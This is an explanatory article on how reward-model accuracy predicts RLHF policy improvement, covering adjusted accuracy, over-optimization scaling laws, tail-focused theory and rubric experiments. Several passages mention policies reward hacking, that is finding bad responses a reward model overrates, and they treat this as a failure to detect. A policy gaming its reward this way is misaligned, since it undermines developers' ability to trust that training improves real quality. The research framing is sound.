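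Some reward-model mistakes can even help. In one of the paper's simulations, a policy chooses among five responses. The correct scores are 1 for the best response, 0.8 for a mediocre one and −1 for each of the other three. The policy initially writes the best response 5% of the time, the mediocre one 50% of the time and one of the bad ones 45% of the time, so its average score is 0. Training pushes each response up or down at a speed equal to its probability times the difference between its score and the average. The push is 0.05 × 1 = 0.05 for the best response and 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.4 for the mediocre one, which is eight times as strong.

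The policy therefore comes to write the mediocre response almost every time. Nearly all samples then get the same score, so reward variance is close to zero and training stalls. If the reward model instead wrongly gives the mediocre response −1, the average score falls to −0.9 and only the best response scores above it. The policy then moves directly towards the best response, even though the reward model no longer distinguishes a mediocre response from a bad one. The researchers proved that the time saved can be arbitrarily long if the best response is rare enough at the start.

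A related effect appeared in a real language model, Qwen3-1.7B, which had to follow two extra instructions in each prompt. One version of the reward gave half a point for each instruction followed, and the other gave a point only for following both. When the model started out much better at one instruction, the half-point reward could leave it following only that one. In that case, the all-or-nothing reward trained the model to follow both instructions in only about half of the runs, and neither in the rest.

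The paper uses these ideas to adjust accuracy. A reward model gets credit for a comparison if

$$r_{\text{rejected}} < \max\{\,r_{\text{preferred}},\ \text{average score of the policy's responses}\,\}.$$

Suppose the reward model gives the preferred response 0.2 and the rejected one 0.6. Ordinary accuracy counts this as a mistake. Adjusted accuracy doesn't count it if the policy's responses to that prompt average 1.0, because training would discourage both responses, but does if they average 0.4, because training would encourage the worse response. To estimate the average, the developer must sample responses from the policy (the researchers used ten per prompt), which takes little compute compared with training.

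The researchers tested both measures with 13 public reward models and four policies of 1 to 3 billion parameters. They ran RLOO three times for each combination and used ArmoRM as the gold reward model. Adjusted accuracy usually had a higher correlation with the policy's improvement than ordinary accuracy did. Choosing the reward model by adjusted accuracy also lost less of the possible improvement. But every correlation was below 0.4, and some were negative. Giving more weight to responses the policy was likely to generate did not consistently help.

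The reward models' RewardBench 2 scores ranged from 30.6 to 84.1, so a narrow range of accuracy can't explain these low correlations. Differences in reward scale can't explain them either, because the researchers normalized the reward scores in every training batch. Chance may have played a part, because with 13 reward models, a correlation of 0.4 has a 95% interval from about −0.2 to 0.8. The same reward models trained all four policies, so the four results aren't independent. The runs were also short, at two passes through about 10,000 prompts. Short runs favour reward models that improve a policy quickly, and the damage from an inaccurate one may only appear later.

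### Training moves the policy away from the tested responses

A reward model's accuracy can vary widely depending on which language model wrote the responses. Of the five reward models that Razin and colleagues trained, the one trained without any of the policy's responses was the most accurate on UltraFeedback, at 76.2%, and the least accurate on the policy's responses, at 58.7%. Reward models with high accuracy on UltraFeedback but low accuracy on the policy's responses were poor at improving the policy and tended to cause reward hacking.

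Testing on the starting policy's responses reveals this problem, but training then changes the policy. Formenti, Agrawal and Garg (2026) explain in *Can You Trust Your Preference Models?* that training favours responses the reward model overrates, and that the reward model's errors may be largest on responses unlike its training data. They trained language models to search for pairs of responses on which several reward models disagree, so that people can label those pairs.

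Over-optimization is training past the point where higher reward-model scores bring better responses. In 2023, Gao, Schulman and Hilton measured it by using a gold reward model's scores as the measure of true quality. Those scores rose roughly with the square root of the policy's Kullback-Leibler divergence from its starting point, then levelled off or declined.

Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, asked how far a policy can usefully move when the reward model has learned from *M* comparisons. In their mathematical model, the improvement in true quality is at most

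$$\sigma\sqrt{2\min\{K,\ \log(1+2pM)\}}.$$

*K* is the divergence from the starting policy, σ is the standard deviation of true quality, and *p* is the share of responses that could answer a given prompt. The limit arises because *M* comparisons involve at most 2*M* responses, of which about 2*pM* are relevant to the prompt. The comparisons contain no information about any other response, so the policy can do no better than find the best of these. Once *K* reaches roughly log(*pM*), moving further from the starting policy doesn't improve true quality and risks over-optimization.

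More comparisons raise the limit slowly. If *pM* is 1,000, the improvement can't exceed 3.9 standard deviations. Ten times as many comparisons raise that to 4.45, an increase of 14%. This calculation is pessimistic in one respect, because it treats the quality of each response as unrelated to that of every other. A real reward model can learn from one comparison that people dislike rambling and apply this to new responses.

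Aouad and colleagues tested the predicted pattern with a 70-billion-parameter gold reward model. They trained much smaller reward models on between 600 and 300,000 comparisons, then used best-of-*n* on 128 new prompts with up to 8,192 responses each. For every reward model, they recorded the highest true quality reached at any *n*. For the smallest reward model, a curve based on the square root of log *M* explained 99.2% of the variation in this peak, compared with 57.1% for a straight line in *M*. A curve based on log *M* explained 99.0%, so the exact formula is less certain than the diminishing returns.

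This experiment also included a method that reweights a fixed set of responses, but did not train a policy. After many PPO updates, a policy may write responses that would never appear among 8,192 samples from the original model, and a reward model's errors on those responses could be much worse.

A penalty for moving away from the starting policy should therefore make accuracy a better predictor of policy quality. Wen and colleagues tested four penalty strengths with PPO. The Spearman correlation between accuracy and policy quality was 0.48 with no penalty, 0.50 with a penalty of 0.01, 0.67 with 0.05, and 0.63 with 0.10. But the correlation with no penalty was 0.61 in their main experiment, so much of this rise could be variation between runs. As the penalty grew, the most accurate reward model also became less likely to produce one of the best policies.

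### Do distinct pairs matter most?

A reasonable argument supports Meta's claim that accuracy on distinct pairs matters most. When a reward model picks the worse of two responses, it lowers the quality of the output by the difference between them. Choosing a dangerous answer over a good one therefore does more damage than choosing the slightly less elegant of two good answers. For best-of-2, this argument is enough to show that each mistake should count in proportion to the difference in quality.

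But in the simulation by Wen and colleagues, the most informative pairs compared middling responses with poor ones for best-of-*n*, and very good responses with middling ones for PPO. Pairs with the largest difference in quality may have been less informative because most of the candidate reward models ranked them correctly, so accuracy on them hardly distinguished the candidates. Ranking such pairs correctly can still be essential to training.

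Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Chasing the Tail*, give a theoretical reason to focus on good responses. With the usual penalty of strength β, the ideal policy multiplies the original probability of each response by

$$e^{r/\beta},$$

where *r* is the response's score. This factor grows exponentially with the score, so mistakes among the highest-scoring responses have by far the largest effect.

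With their formula, we can compare two reward models with equal accuracy. Both score responses by their percentile in quality, but one reverses the order of the worst half of responses and the other reverses the order of the best half. Each gets a pair wrong only when both responses fall in its reversed half, which happens 25% of the time, so both are 75% accurate. The table shows the average quality percentile of the trained policy's responses as the policy moves further from its starting point.

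| Divergence from the starting policy | Perfect reward model | Worst half reversed | Best half reversed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50 | 50 | 50 |
| 0.65 | 81 | 79 | 63 |
| 1.30 | 90 | 90 | 60 |
| 2.00 | 95 | 95 | 55 |

The reward model that misorders poor responses soon trains the policy as well as a perfect one would. The reward model that misorders good responses improves the policy a little at first, then makes it worse, which is the usual pattern of over-optimization. Zhang and colleagues calculate that a reward model which correctly identifies and orders the top 40% of responses is close to ideal, even if it misjudges the rest.

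They also ran an experiment with rubrics, which are lists of weighted criteria for a good answer to a given prompt. GPT-4.1 wrote the rubrics, and the smaller GPT-4.1-mini checked which criteria each response met. A response's reward was the share of the total weight it earned. To improve a rubric, GPT-4.1 compared two responses and added criteria that separated them. The "good" pairs of responses came from Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, and the "great" pairs from the stronger Gemini 2.5 Pro. The researchers then trained Qwen3-8B-Base with each set of rubrics and measured how often its answers beat those of Qwen3-8B, a finished model of the same size.

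| Rubrics | General prompts | Arena prompts | Health | Finance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Based on the prompt alone | 31.3% | 29.7% | 21.7% | 37.2% |
| Improved with one good pair | 33.5% | 32.8% | 22.4% | 39.1% |
| Improved with one great pair | 36.8% | 33.1% | 26.5% | 42.2% |
| Improved with four great pairs | 38.7% | 34.7% | 31.4% | 48.9% |
| Improved with four great pairs from varied models | 39.7% | 35.1% | 34.4% | 49.6% |

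One great pair did better than one good pair in all four columns, by 0.3 to 4.1 points. With 1,000 test prompts, the difference between two such percentages has a standard error of about 2 points, so no single gap is convincing, but the direction is consistent. The advantage may come from great responses being closer to the top of the quality range, or from their containing more ideas for GPT-4.1 to turn into criteria. GPT-4.1 also judged the finished policies. The experiment supports the theory only indirectly because it used rubrics, not reward models trained on human comparisons.

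Meta's claim is therefore too general. Accuracy on distinct pairs matters most for light selection, while longer training depends more on telling good responses apart. But one kind of distinct pair remains important throughout, because a policy that hacks its reward has found a bad response that the reward model scores above a good one. Annotators might call the good response "significantly better", yet an ordinary test set would miss the error because no model had written that kind of bad response when the developer collected the pairs.

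Pairs of good responses are also the hardest to label, so a useful test needs either several votes on each pair or edited responses like those Meta collected for Llama 3. A developer who plans to use PPO could keep a few hundred distinct pairs to catch gross failures and spend most of the annotation budget on good responses. A short trial of PPO would also be useful. Annotators could compare its highest-scoring responses, where any overrated ones are most likely to appear, with ordinary responses.
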